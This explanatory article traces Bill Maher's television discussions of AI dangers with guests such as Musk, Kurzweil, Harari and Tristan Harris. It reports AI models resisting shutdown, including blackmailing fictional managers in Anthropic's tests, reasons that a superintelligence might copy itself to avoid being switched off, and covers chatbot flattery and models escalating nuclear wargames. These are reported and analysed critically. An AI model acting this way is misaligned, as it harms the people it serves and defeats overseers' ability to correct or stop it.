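# Bill Maher on the dangers of artificial intelligence

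## Maher's programme and its early discussions of AI

Bill Maher is an American comedian who hosts *Real Time with Bill Maher*, a weekly political talk show on HBO. Since 2023 he has talked about artificial intelligence on the show with growing alarm, at first in questions to guests and later in his own monologues. In April 2026, according to TV Insider's *Bill Maher Takes Bold Stance on AI With Dire Warning*, he told viewers it was "time to shut the whole thing down" until people could work out what was going on.

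Maher began in stand-up. HBO aired his first special in 1989, and its parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, counted 12 solo specials for the channel by 2024. From 1993 to 2002 he hosted *Politically Incorrect*, first on Comedy Central and then on ABC. *Real Time* followed in February 2003, and HBO has renewed it through 2028. In 2022 he added *Club Random*, a podcast of informal one-to-one conversations.

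An episode of *Real Time* lasts an hour. Maher opens with a monologue, interviews one guest, then debates the week's news with two others. The closing segment, New Rules, ends with a scripted commentary of several minutes on one subject, which Maher delivers without anyone responding. Afterwards the guests stay for Overtime, a short discussion of viewers' questions.

The show's television audience has shrunk from about 1.3 to 1.6 million US viewers per episode in the first three months of 2020 to between 0.5 and 0.8 million in 2024. On 1 August 2025, only 0.37 million people watched. These figures cover only the HBO broadcast, not the Saturday repeat on CNN, the audio podcast, the clips on YouTube or streaming on Max, which Icon Vs. Icon's *Real Time With Bill Maher Guests Revealed for September 27th Episode* (2024) gives as the show's other outlet. Some of the missing viewers may have changed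 how they watch. HBO's publicity instead cites a 2023 list on which the news site Mediaite ranked Maher sixth among the most influential people in news media, because his guests' remarks fill social media on Saturdays and carry over into the Sunday interviews.

### Elon Musk, April 2023

Maher interviewed Elon Musk on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Musk, who then ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, had been warning about AI for years. *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) described him promoting a documentary about AI and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. A month before the interview, he had joined other technology executives in an open letter on the dangers of AI to civilisation (*Elon Musk reiterates AI regulation, suggests institution for oversight*, Geo News, 2023).

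Musk made a fairly modest request on *Real Time*. He argued that if AI is a potential risk to the public, some regulatory body should oversee the companies "so that they don't cut corners and do something potentially dangerous", as quoted in InsideHook's *Elon Musk Visited “Real Time” To Talk AI and Social Media*. Geo News transcribed the sentence slightly differently, but with the same meaning. Musk compared the regulator to a referee. The comparison suits the problem, because a company that stops to test its product loses ground to rivals that don't, while a rule that binds every company leaves their relative positions unchanged. But Musk's sentence doesn't specify who would write the rules, or whether the regulator could block a release or only fine a company afterwards. InsideHook described AI as a subject on which the two men overlapped, and reported no question from Maher on either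 point.

Musk also said that some people want AI regardless of the danger, such as the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wants it in order to live longer. Kurzweil spoke for himself on the show a year later.

AI took up little of Maher's interview with Elon Musk. Jacobin's *Bill Maher’s Slobbering Elon Musk Interview Was an Insult to Our Intelligence* estimates that the interview ran for roughly twenty minutes, long enough that the show dropped its usual mid-panel comedy piece. Much of it was about the "woke mind virus", Musk's name for attitudes he considers hostile to merit and free speech. The two men got to AI only late in the interview. InsideHook's reviewer, Tobias Carroll, regretted this because he found the AI discussion far more interesting than their agreement about wokeness.

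Other reviewers did not mention AI. Mediaite's *‘Back To You Being a Genius’* called the interview "fawning" and cited Maher telling Musk that he was a genius, likable, and right about almost everything. McClure (2023), in *Bill Maher calls Elon Musk "a likable guy"*, was also unimpressed, and The Daily Beast made the same complaint in its headline, *Bill Maher Drools All Over Elon Musk in Softball Sitdown*. Jacobin acknowledged that television interviewers seldom challenge the rich and powerful, but thought Maher was servile even by that standard.

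The complaint looks fair. Maher voiced only one clear disagreement, over Musk's wish for people to have more babies and raise them on Mars. He repeated it on Club Random the next Monday, but was otherwise full of praise and said that the two had spent time together after the taping, as Syme reported in *Bill Maher says he 'loved' talking to Elon Musk*. This friendliness mattered for the AI part of the interview because Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it, so he was calling for regulation that would affect a company with which he had a history. That doesn't make him wrong about regulation, but a less friendly host would have asked about it. Maher continued to trust Musk on AI. Hollywood Entertainment News' *Bill Maher Takes Bold Stance on AI With Dire Warning* quoted him conceding in 2026 that Musk may have "lost it on a few things" but still calling him "the smartest"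 on the subject.

### Ray Kurzweil, June 2024

Kurzweil was the interview guest on 28 June 2024, the night after a presidential debate, and had a new book to discuss, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The radio programme Science Friday described the singularity as the idea that humans and machines will merge in the next stage of evolution. Kurzweil popularised the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*.

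Maher presented himself as a beginner, saying he had only ever thought about AI because of a Steven Spielberg film he hadn't liked. He was joking, since he had discussed the subject with Musk fourteen months earlier, but he probably hadn't paid it much attention. He also asked whether Kurzweil still took 200 supplement pills a day, and Kurzweil said he was down to 70. InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Ray Kurzweil Debated AI on a New “Real Time”* has the fullest account of what followed.

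Kurzweil's main prediction was hybrid intelligence, in which people add machine intelligence to their own minds. He told Maher that people would be "just like we are now", except a lot more intelligent. He granted that AI had limits and did not make art as a master artist would. In his books, this merger depends on nanotechnology devices small enough to travel through the blood and connect the brain to external computers.

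Maher's first serious objection was to the nanotechnology. He brought up "grey goo", an old thought experiment in which tiny machines endlessly copy themselves out of whatever matter is around them until they have consumed everything alive. Kurzweil answered that nuclear weapons also threaten everyone, and that catastrophe has not yet happened. Maher replied that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by attacking.

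This is Maher's sharpest point about AI in these four programmes. Kurzweil reasoned from a single case that because humanity has survived one terrible technology, it can expect to survive another. His argument holds only if whatever restrained the nuclear powers will also restrain AI. Deterrence requires an attacker that the victim can identify and that has something to lose. A swarm of self-copying machines that escaped from a laboratory would have nothing to lose, so threats wouldn't deter it. Nor would they deter a superintelligence that didn't care about its own destruction the way a government does.

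Still, Maher gave a good reason not to take comfort from the nuclear example, but no particular reason to think that a disaster is likely. Fear of retaliation was only one of the restraints on nuclear weapons. Bombs also need rare materials that inspectors can track, and governments signed treaties to limit how many they built. AI might have similar bottlenecks that governments could watch, even without the threat of retaliation. Deterrence is also an odd safeguard to wish for, because although it has worked so far, a single failure could put the whole world at risk.

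Maher then asked about jobs. Kurzweil said that technology had always affected certain industries and that new jobs would appear, as they had before. When Maher asked which jobs, Kurzweil did not name any and said he did not see the matter as humans versus AI.

Kurzweil's answer looks like a dodge on television, and partly it was one, though nobody in 1900 could have named the job of web designer either. Its weakness is that AI may not follow the historical pattern. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others that people still did better, and new jobs grew up around those. If AI can learn the new tasks about as fast as people can, there may be much less left for people to do. Hybrid intelligence is in a way Kurzweil's answer to this, since a person who has merged with AI no longer competes with it. But the merger would help people who lose their jobs only if it came before the layoffs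 and at a price they could pay while unemployed. Maher's question was a good one, but he dropped it too early.

Kurzweil predicted that AI would improve sex by giving people a richer imagination, but Maher doubted this would be true for everyone. Maher worried that a mostly virtual life would be bad for human bodies, and said he didn't know whether he wanted to live in "this brave new world". He then told Kurzweil he hoped to have him back in 20 years.

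### Yuval Noah Harari and Ian Bremmer, September 2024

Maher had been the sceptic with Kurzweil, but on 27 September 2024 his guest Yuval Noah Harari was more worried about AI than he was. Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, had just published *Nexus*, a history of information networks that ends with AI. He sat on the panel with Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Maher raised the subject by mentioning President Biden's warning about AI in a speech to the United Nations that week, according to InsideHook's *This Week’s “Real Time With Bill Maher” Covered the Local*.

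Harari said that humanity tends to solve problems and then find they were the wrong ones. Maher asked, in effect, what the right problem was. Harari answered that AI is "not a tool, it's an agent", and that people will therefore have to handle it differently from earlier inventions.

He had explained the idea at more length to Bremmer that March, in an on-stage conversation in New York that GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* summarises. People decide what a printing press prints and where a bomb falls, but an AI system can make decisions without a person approving each one, and it can produce stories and images that no person made. Harari concludes that AI is the first technology able to take power away from people, whereas every earlier one gave some people more of it. He worried most that if machines can imitate intimacy, people may no longer be able to trust that they are talking to another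 person. Democracy depends on citizens being able to talk to one another. He called the possible result "a social weapon of mass destruction" and added that it scares dictators too.

On *Real Time*, Harari applied the argument to a more familiar case when he defended human editors and complained about how much of their work algorithms now do. The example is useful because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. The software that ranks social media feeds, which Maher had long disliked for other reasons, chooses what millions of people read, and no employee reviews each choice.

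The example also gives reason to doubt the thesis. A company wrote the ranking software, instructed it to keep people scrolling, makes money when they do, and could change the instruction at any time. Calling the software an agent risks excusing the company, as if the software had wanted the result. But the company did not foresee most of the software's individual choices and often can't explain them afterwards, which makes the software unlike a simple tool such as a hammer. Both descriptions, tool and agent, are probably partly right, and which one lawmakers rely on makes a practical difference. Holding the user responsible is often enough for a tool, but an agent has to be tested before release because its users may not know what it will do.

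Bremmer argued that the United States and China needed to talk soon about arms control agreements for AI. Whether or not he had seen the June programme, his argument bears on what Maher had said there about mutually assured destruction, because an agreement might work where fear of retaliation can't. But Maher was far from having a view of his own on this. On the same panel, he called the UN a "joke", though he didn't want to abolish it, while both guests defended it and Harari pointed out how long institutions take to build. A treaty between two governments would not have to go through the UN, but it would still need some body that both sides trusted to check compliance. Maher, who had opened the subject with a president's warning to the UN, did not suggest where that body would come from.

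### The panel of May 2025

By the following spring, AI had become an ordinary topic for the show's panels. On 9 May 2025, Republican congressman Mike Lawler of New York and Democratic strategist Donna Brazile discussed it in an episode that also covered the new Pope and the state of the Democratic Party. InsideHook's *“Real Time With Bill Maher” Covered AI Hallucinations and Robot Uprisings* described the AI discussion as the most interesting part of the panel's conversation.

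Maher began by saying that robots were "going to fight back" and that he no longer even swore at his car. He then turned to the recent rise in AI hallucinations. A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, as fluently and confidently as a true one. It happens because a language model builds its answer from words that are likely to follow one another, given the text it learned from. The likely answer is usually correct when the subject is well documented, but the model can still produce a sentence that sounds right about a more obscure subject, on which it may have had little text to learn from.

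Lawler gave his own example. The television host Chris Cuomo had once wished him a happy Hanukkah after asking ChatGPT whether Lawler was Jewish and being told yes. Lawler is Catholic. One anecdote about a harmless mistake can't show whether such errors were becoming more common, but it does show how they spread. Cuomo is a professional newsman, yet he passed the answer on without checking it, even though the fact was easy to look up. Much of the damage from hallucinations depends on people repeating them unchecked.

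The conversation covered both machines that get a congressman's religion wrong and machines that rise up against their owners. These worries are compatible, even though the first is that AI is worse than people think and the second is that it is better. A system can be very capable at some tasks and unreliable at others, and people may give it responsibility because of what it does well.

Lawler called for more regulation of the industry. Musk had asked for much the same thing two years before, but Lawler, as a member of Congress, could vote on it. InsideHook noted that it was not yet clear what the legislation might look like. Maher was still fairly relaxed about the robots, saying, "We can still unplug them."

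This was literally true of a chatbot in 2025, since the company running it could switch off the servers. But the people in charge would have to notice in time that something had gone wrong, and be willing to do without a system that their customers, perhaps including hospitals and banks, had come to rely on. A superintelligence would be even harder to switch off. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running, so a system that could outthink its operators would have a reason to resist being shut down, for instance by first copying itself to other computers.

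## From social media to AI: the interviews with Tristan Harris

Tristan Harris made his fifth visit to *Real Time* on 1 August 2025 and told Maher that AI models were already trying to preserve themselves. Less than three months earlier, Maher had said that people could still unplug the robots. Harris had made his name as a critic of social media, and much of what he says about AI grew out of that work.

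Harris studied at Stanford, became a technology entrepreneur and then worked at Google as a design ethicist, someone who considers how a product's design affects its users. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a 2017 Stanford eCorner talk, he argued that human brains are no match for the engineers and designers who compete for their attention. At the time he was running a movement called Time Well Spent, and he later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the same problem.

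### Maher's attacks on social media

Maher was criticizing the same companies before Harris first appeared on his show. In a New Rule on 12 May 2017, he called the heads of social media firms "tobacco farmers in T-shirts selling an addictive product to children", as TheWrap's *Bill Maher Calls Apple, Google, Facebook ‘Essentially Drug Dealers’* reported. He said Philip Morris only wanted your lungs, but "the App Store wants your soul". He also complained that the average person interacts with a phone more than 2,600 times a day.

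The commentary drew on Harris indirectly, through a report Maher cited from *60 Minutes*, the CBS news programme, about how Silicon Valley designs its products so that people feel compelled to keep checking them. Thrive Global's *Bill Maher* identified this as an interview with Harris, and KQED dated the segment to the month before. Maher had Harris on the show on 2 June, three weeks after the New Rule.

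The tobacco comparison describes the companies' motive better than the harm they cause. Tobacco and social media companies both earn more from customers who can't stop. But smoking is bad for nearly everyone who keeps it up, while people use social media in very different ways and some get a lot out of it. The comparison also leaves out that social media is mostly free to its users because advertisers pay for their attention, whereas smokers buy their own cigarettes.

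Harris made this his main point when he returned on 6 November 2020, the Friday after the presidential election, having just appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary in which technology insiders criticise the industry. He told Maher that under this business model people are worth more when they are "addicted, distracted, outraged, narcissistic, polarized, and disinformed" than when they are thriving, according to Fox News' *Maher blasts Big Tech, rips Twitter for censoring Trump's CBP chief*. The software learns what holds each user's attention and supplies more of it, until everyone is living in what Harris called "a micro-reality", sure that their own side is right (InsideHook 2020). The film portrays the software as three actors who decide how to manipulate a user. Maher asked whether that was really what happened, only without the people, and called it "evil" when Harris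 said it was.

By 24 September 2021 Maher was introducing Harris as "the guy who keeps it real for us on Big Tech". That week they discussed the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation of Facebook. Harris said Facebook's algorithm "selects for whoever says the most divisive thing" and so rewarded political parties for going negative, as InsideHook's *Bill Maher Weighs In on National Anthems and Social Media* recounts.

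Maher also accused these companies of censorship. In 2020 he objected when Twitter suspended a border official who had praised Trump's wall, and in 2021 he objected to Facebook's blocking of posts saying COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Harris agreed with him about the Facebook posts. Harris was a good ally for Maher because he complained mainly about what the software promotes, which a company can change without deleting anyone's opinion. He distinguished freedom of speech from "freedom of reach", the power to put any remark in front of a stadium-sized audience. Somebody still has to decide which posts spread, however, so the distinction doesn't remove the problem. Maher asked him how to protect free speech without seeming to censor, and complained that there was no "bullshit detector".

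Maher has since become harder on users. On 20 March 2026, in the same episode as his latest interview with Harris, his New Rule mocked people with "Terminally Online Disease", who scroll all day and feel they must have an opinion on everything. Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher’s new rule* (2026), a blog post by someone who usually enjoys the segment, called it "pretty curmudgeonly". The mockery also fits poorly with Maher's 2017 commentary, because if the apps are like cigarettes, the people hooked on them deserve some of the sympathy that smokers get.

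### The race to release

Harris turned to AI soon after ChatGPT came out. In a television interview four months after the launch, transcribed in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, he said the release had been "like firing the starting gun". Every other company concluded that it had to release its own product or lose to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. He returned to *Real Time* that October, between Maher's interviews with Musk and Kurzweil.

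The argument has the same form for AI as for social media. Suppose one social media company finds a harmful way to hold people's attention. A rival that refuses to copy it loses users, then advertisers, and eventually its influence over the industry. AI companies compete to release the most capable model first, and testing slows them down, which is why Musk had wanted a referee. No executive has to be wicked for this to happen. Talk Easy's *Tristan Harris* quotes Harris as saying that companies are deploying the technology "under the maximum incentive to cut corners on safety".

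Facebook's users weren't its paying customers, so it could make them miserable without losing much revenue as long as they kept scrolling. In contrast, many of the customers for AI are firms that pay for it and will leave if it gives them wrong answers or loses their data, which gives the seller a reason to test it. But customers mainly care about harm to themselves. A bank has no particular reason to ask whether the model that sorts its documents would also help a stranger break into a hospital's computers. Harris's argument is most convincing for dangers like that one, which harm people other than the buyer and seller.

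He also relies on what people in the industry tell him privately. He has said that calls from inside AI laboratories felt like hearing from Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb. In a November 2025 podcast interview, he argued that a handful of chief executives accept serious risks of extinction in private while promising abundance in public, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). This may be true, but listeners have only Harris's word for what the callers said and how many others at those laboratories disagreed with them. His argument about incentives is better evidence because anyone can check its steps.

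### August 2025: models that protect themselves

Maher opened the August 2025 interview by asking what had changed since Harris's last visit. Harris answered with "AI uncontrollability", meaning models trying to preserve themselves under threat. He said it wasn't about one company but "about the nature of AI itself." Maher was exasperated that nobody had seen it coming. "This has been in every movie since I was a teenager!" he said, as InsideHook's *Bill Maher Returned From Summer Break With AI On His Mind* reports.

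The best-known evidence for Harris's claim that summer was Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models in invented scenarios for behaviour such as blackmail. If a model blackmails a fictional manager to avoid a shutdown, its training has not ruled blackmail out, which is worth knowing before a company gives it access to real email. But the experiment can't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office. The researchers choose the threat and the model's other options, and a scenario with few other ways out will produce more blackmail than one with an obvious honest alternative. The model may also recognise the test and behave better or worse because of it.

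Such results deserve to be taken seriously. Car makers learn from crashing cars into walls under conditions that few drivers will meet. A model with millions of users will also end up in some very strange situations, so behaviour that is rare per conversation can still occur regularly.

If models from several developers behave alike, Harris was justified in saying that the problem wasn't confined to one company. Attributing it to "the nature of AI itself" is a stronger claim. The leading companies train their models by similar methods on much the same text, so a shared fault could come from that training, and different training might remove it. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, but the people who train a model still partly control how strongly it acts on that reason.

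Maher's point about films is more interesting than he made it sound, because language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. A model given text about its own coming shutdown may resort to blackmail because it is continuing the story in the way such stories usually go. In that case the films would be part of the cause, even though they aren't evidence of how real machines behave, and engineers would have something to work on.

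Harris then discussed the speed and scale at which companies were releasing the technology. Maher worried "that some people's brains will atrophy" if they let machines do their thinking, and he soon raised this fear in his own monologues.

The two men then turned to China. People who oppose slowing down AI development often say that if American companies pause, Chinese ones will win. Harris replied that the winner would be whoever is "better at governing the technology", and that having the most advanced version mattered less. American companies led the world in social media, for example, but that did not protect the country from its harms. Harris had told Maher in 2020 that the national psyche was "now fractured against itself".

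The reply works less well for military uses. A country that governs AI wisely at home may still be vulnerable if a rival's AI is much better at breaking into its power grid. To address that threat, Harris needs the two countries to agree on limits, which he eventually called for the following March.

### March 2026: five companies and the intelligence curse

Harris returned on 20 March 2026 to discuss *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary in which he appears. He hoped it would give optimists and pessimists "a shared common moment", according to InsideHook's *Bill Maher Discussed AI and the “Anti-Human Future”*. He also said, "This is heading towards an anti-human future," after describing an economy in which five companies hold all the wealth and asking what would happen once American GDP came from AI instead of human labour.

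This prediction is in tension with his argument about the race. Companies competing hard enough to cut corners on safety should also undercut each other on price, which would pass much of the gain from AI to their customers. Five companies can keep all the wealth only if nobody else can catch up with them. The two ideas are consistent if the race is so expensive that most companies drop out and the rest can then charge what they like. That could happen, but it is a further assumption.

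Harris also brought up the "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to end up poor and badly governed. Most modern governments are funded largely by taxes on people's work, so they have a selfish reason to run schools and hospitals: educated and healthy workers earn more and pay more tax. They also have a reason to listen to workers, who can strike or leave. An oil state can collect its money from a few wells, so its revenue depends little on whether its citizens can read. If AI came to do most of the work, a government could similarly collect its money from a few AI companies. A new data centre would then bring in more revenue than a new school, and people whose labour was no longer needed would have lost their best means of making the government listen to them.

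Each step is plausible, and the mechanism could work even if AI were perfectly obedient. That makes it a useful addition to Maher's worries, which had mostly been about robots fighting back and jobs disappearing.

The argument's weak point is that governments have reasons besides tax revenue to look after people. Most pensioners don't work, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them, largely because they vote. Norway was already a working democracy when it found oil, and it has avoided the problems of the worst oil states. So the curse seems most likely where institutions are already weak. Someone who believes in the curse would answer that votes count only while the people with money and weapons respect the result, and that those people have so far needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to cooperate with them. AI might reduce that need too. The argument is strong enough to justify protecting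 voters' power early, but too speculative to support Harris's statement about where things are "heading".

### The nuclear war games

Harris and Maher also discussed a recent study that, according to InsideHook, "found that AI was more likely to cause nuclear war than humans". InsideHook didn't name the study, but it was probably by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, who had published his widely covered results a month earlier.

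In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action, and chose its actual move, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

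At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. In 76% of the games, a model threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation raised its already extreme choices to the maximum. No model surrendered or made even a small concession, although eight of the 30 actions would have allowed it.

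King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), made the result easy to misread. The 95% in the headline refers to signalling, which covers threats and alerts, but Payne, quoted further down, uses the same figure for the use of tactical weapons. Both are correct, because both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games and at least one side used tactical weapons in 95% of games.

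Neither figure shows that people would have been more careful in the same position, because AI played AI in every game. Payne points out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But leaders in those decades could have died in a war they started, a risk his models didn't face. His rules also rewarded aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Human players who knew that nobody would get hurt might well have used nuclear weapons too.

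A better source for the claim would have been an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which did include people. They gave language models and national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. That gives Harris and Maher some support, although greater aggression in an exercise falls well short of showing that the models are more likely to start a nuclear war.

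Leo Keay, a nuclear strategy researcher, argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that the King's simulations offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". He ran his own simulations with more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine and historical cases. The simulated sides still used nuclear weapons, usually when one side was about to lose the conventional war, but their use tended to stay limited, and the fighting most often ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay thinks public debate about AI and nuclear weapons swings between hype and fear, and the discussion on *Real Time* was closer to fear.

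Payne was more careful than the television summary. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that such models already advise human strategists. His most worrying result for that use is probably the effect of deadlines. In games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. An official who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it almost too cautious and badly misjudged the advice it would give in an emergency. The three models also behaved quite differently under identical rules, which is another reason to doubt that any such behaviour is part of "the nature of AI itself".

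### Harris's remedies

During the March interview, Harris and Maher asked the studio audience whether anyone was comfortable with where the technology was going, and nobody said they were. This is worthless as a poll because the audience had chosen to come to Maher's show and had just been hearing about nuclear war, and anyone who was comfortable would have had to say so in front of a worried crowd.

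It does illustrate the first of Harris's remedies, common knowledge. In the strict sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If many people worry about AI but each assumes that the others are calm, they will probably all keep quiet. Harris's model is a 1983 television film about nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. People had known about the bomb for decades, but the film made a huge audience face it on the same evening. Tristan Harris told the podcaster Sam Harris, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, that Ronald Reagan saw the film too and was depressed for weeks. Tristan Harris evidently hopes that *The AI Doc* can do something similar. That will be harder now that people seldom watch the same thing at the same time.

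He also asked for international limits on certain kinds of AI and for much more regulation. InsideHook's reviewer thought this was "pretty common-sensical", and few people would object to proposals this general. But they are in some tension with Harris's talk of AI's "uncontrollability", which gives viewers little reason to bother with regulation. If AI is uncontrollable by nature, rules about testing and liability won't control it, and the only sensible policy is to stop building it. If the trouble comes from companies rushing, rules that slow them all down equally could do a lot of good. His account of incentives and his remark that the race with China depends on who governs the technology better both support the second view.

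The international limits are the hardest part because they would need trusted inspectors, as would the arms control agreements that Bremmer proposed on the show in 2024.

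## Monologues on flattery, lost skills and lost jobs

On 8 August 2025, a week after Harris told him that AI models were trying to preserve themselves, Maher used the closing commentary of *Real Time* to make a smaller complaint, that chatbots flatter people. He said people had stopped reading and asked a chatbot instead, and that its answer might be right or wrong but always came with a compliment. His example was "Can I drink milk if it's lumpy? Great question!"

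Maher then turned to other products that praise people for very little, according to Fox News' *Bill Maher slams AI for 'a-- kissing' its human users*. A fitness watch tells its owner that he "smashed it", and a cash machine sets off fireworks on his birthday. The language app Duolingo told Maher he was "on fire" when he had only got as far as *por favor*. InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Guests Talked Caitlin Clark and AI Flattery* reports that Cologuard, a home test for colon cancer, congratulated him for boxing up his sample. Maher blamed an "extremely needy" public for wanting this praise, and said that people who rely on "sycophants and yes-men" reminded him of President Trump.

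The comparison with Trump works better than the one with the cash machine. Somebody at the bank wrote the machine's birthday greeting in advance, and it can't mislead the customer. A chatbot responds to what the user has just typed, so it can praise a bad business plan or agree that a quarrel was all the other person's fault. A president surrounded by yes-men has the same problem, because he stops hearing when he is wrong. Maher's milk example is harmless flattery, because the chatbot can call it a great question and still tell the user to throw the milk away.

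### Why chatbots flatter

Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Much of it comes from training. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer shows people pairs of its answers and asks which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

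In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in real rating data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views, and that they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

In April 2025, a few months before Maher's commentary, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Maher was therefore partly right to blame the public. But users who click thumbs-up after one pleasant answer haven't asked for a machine that agrees with everything, and OpenAI decides how much their clicks count.

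*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) is probably the best measurement of how chatbot flattery affects users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to resolve the conflict. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason not to fix the problem.

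The experiments measured people's intentions right after a conversation, so they can't show whether anyone lost a friend as a result. But they support Maher's complaint better than anything he mentioned.

### AI companions and the 80% survey

Maher thought that flattery was also ruining relationships. Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher's Latest Rule* (2025) describes a New Rule he delivered in February 2025 about American women with AI boyfriends. In August he turned to Gen Z, people born between 1997 and 2012. He asked why they would put up with a human partner who "has needs and thoughts different than yours" when everything else in life is set to "worship". He singled out Ani, a companion character from Musk's company xAI, for taking the flattery to a new level, although he otherwise trusts Musk on AI.

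His evidence was a survey by Joi AI, a company that sells AI companions, in which 80% of Gen Z respondents said they would consider marrying an AI. TechRadar asked the company how it conducted the survey but had received no details when it published *Would you marry an AI?*. The question was also conditional, since respondents said they would marry an AI "if it were legal", according to NDTV's *GenZ Believes They Could Marry AI, Replace Human Connections* (2025). Joi AI surveyed 2,000 people, but without knowing how it found them, we can't tell whether they represent Gen Z. If they were its own customers, even a much larger sample wouldn't be representative.

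Other surveys give much lower figures. The youth research firm YPulse found that 17% of 18-to-24-year-olds were interested in having an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, and its *And on the topic of AI* (2025) directly disputed the 80% figure. Marriage is a bigger step than dating, so if anything fewer people should want it. Joi AI also reported that three in four respondents thought AI partners could fully replace human companionship, but in a YouGov survey cited in ANSI's *AI Relationships*, 25% of young adults thought AI could replace real-life romance in the future.

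When Brigham Young University researchers asked US adults about their behaviour, 19% said they had chatted with an AI romantic partner, and 21% of those said they preferred it to talking with a real person, according to *How AI Chatbots Create Artificial Intimacy*. Those who preferred the AI make up about 4% of adults, or roughly ten million people. Maher was describing a real trend, but he chose a poor statistic to support it.

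### "A lobotomy with a monthly fee"

Graduating students reacted badly when several American speakers talked about AI in May 2026. Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, called it "the next industrial revolution" at the University of Central Florida on 8 May and was surprised when students booed. The next day the record executive Scott Borchetta told graduates at Middle Tennessee State University that AI was rewriting music production. Fortune (2026) reported that when they booed, he told them to "deal with it". At another college an AI system read out the graduates' names and missed some of them, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). Harvard graduates cheered when the comedian Ronny Chieng told them to destroy AI, Velasco reported in *Ronny Chieng Tells Harvard to ‘Destroy AI’ as Graduates Cheer*.

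Maher gave his version of a graduation speech on 5 June, in a New Rule titled "Grad GPT". The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes the blog Why Evolution Is True, summarised it two days later. Maher sympathised with graduates who feared for their jobs, but he also mocked students' ignorance of mathematics, history and geography. He asked why they would bother to learn anything when ChatGPT supplies the answer and compliments them on the question.

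Maher granted that everyone wants "the good parts of AI", such as solving medical mysteries and finding clean energy, but said most people would never use it for that. For them, he said, AI is "a lobotomy with a monthly fee" that they use because they have forgotten how to make toast.

Maher's concession is bigger than he made it sound. Hardly anyone who takes antibiotics could have discovered them, and if AI helps a few laboratories find a cancer drug, the people who asked a chatbot about toast can take it too. His argument works only if the everyday harm is large enough to weigh against such benefits, which depends on what AI does to its users.

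His examples don't settle this. Most of the class of 2026 started college in the autumn of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so they had it for nearly their whole degree. But they should have learned basic mathematics and geography at school, before it existed. Maher also blamed the schools for passing students who hadn't learned the material, and the schools are more likely to blame for this particular failing.

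### Evidence on learning and memory

In June, Maher was complaining about what psychologists call "cognitive offloading", or handing mental work to a tool, though he had mocked the term five weeks earlier. Why Evolution Is True noted that he did so in a New Rule about "pedantic bullshit" he was tired of hearing.

The largest of the well-known experiments supports him, with a qualification. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that neither group could use a chatbot for. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints but not answers, did far better than the control group in practice and about as well in the exam. So the harm came from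 being able to copy answers, and changing the software mostly removed it.

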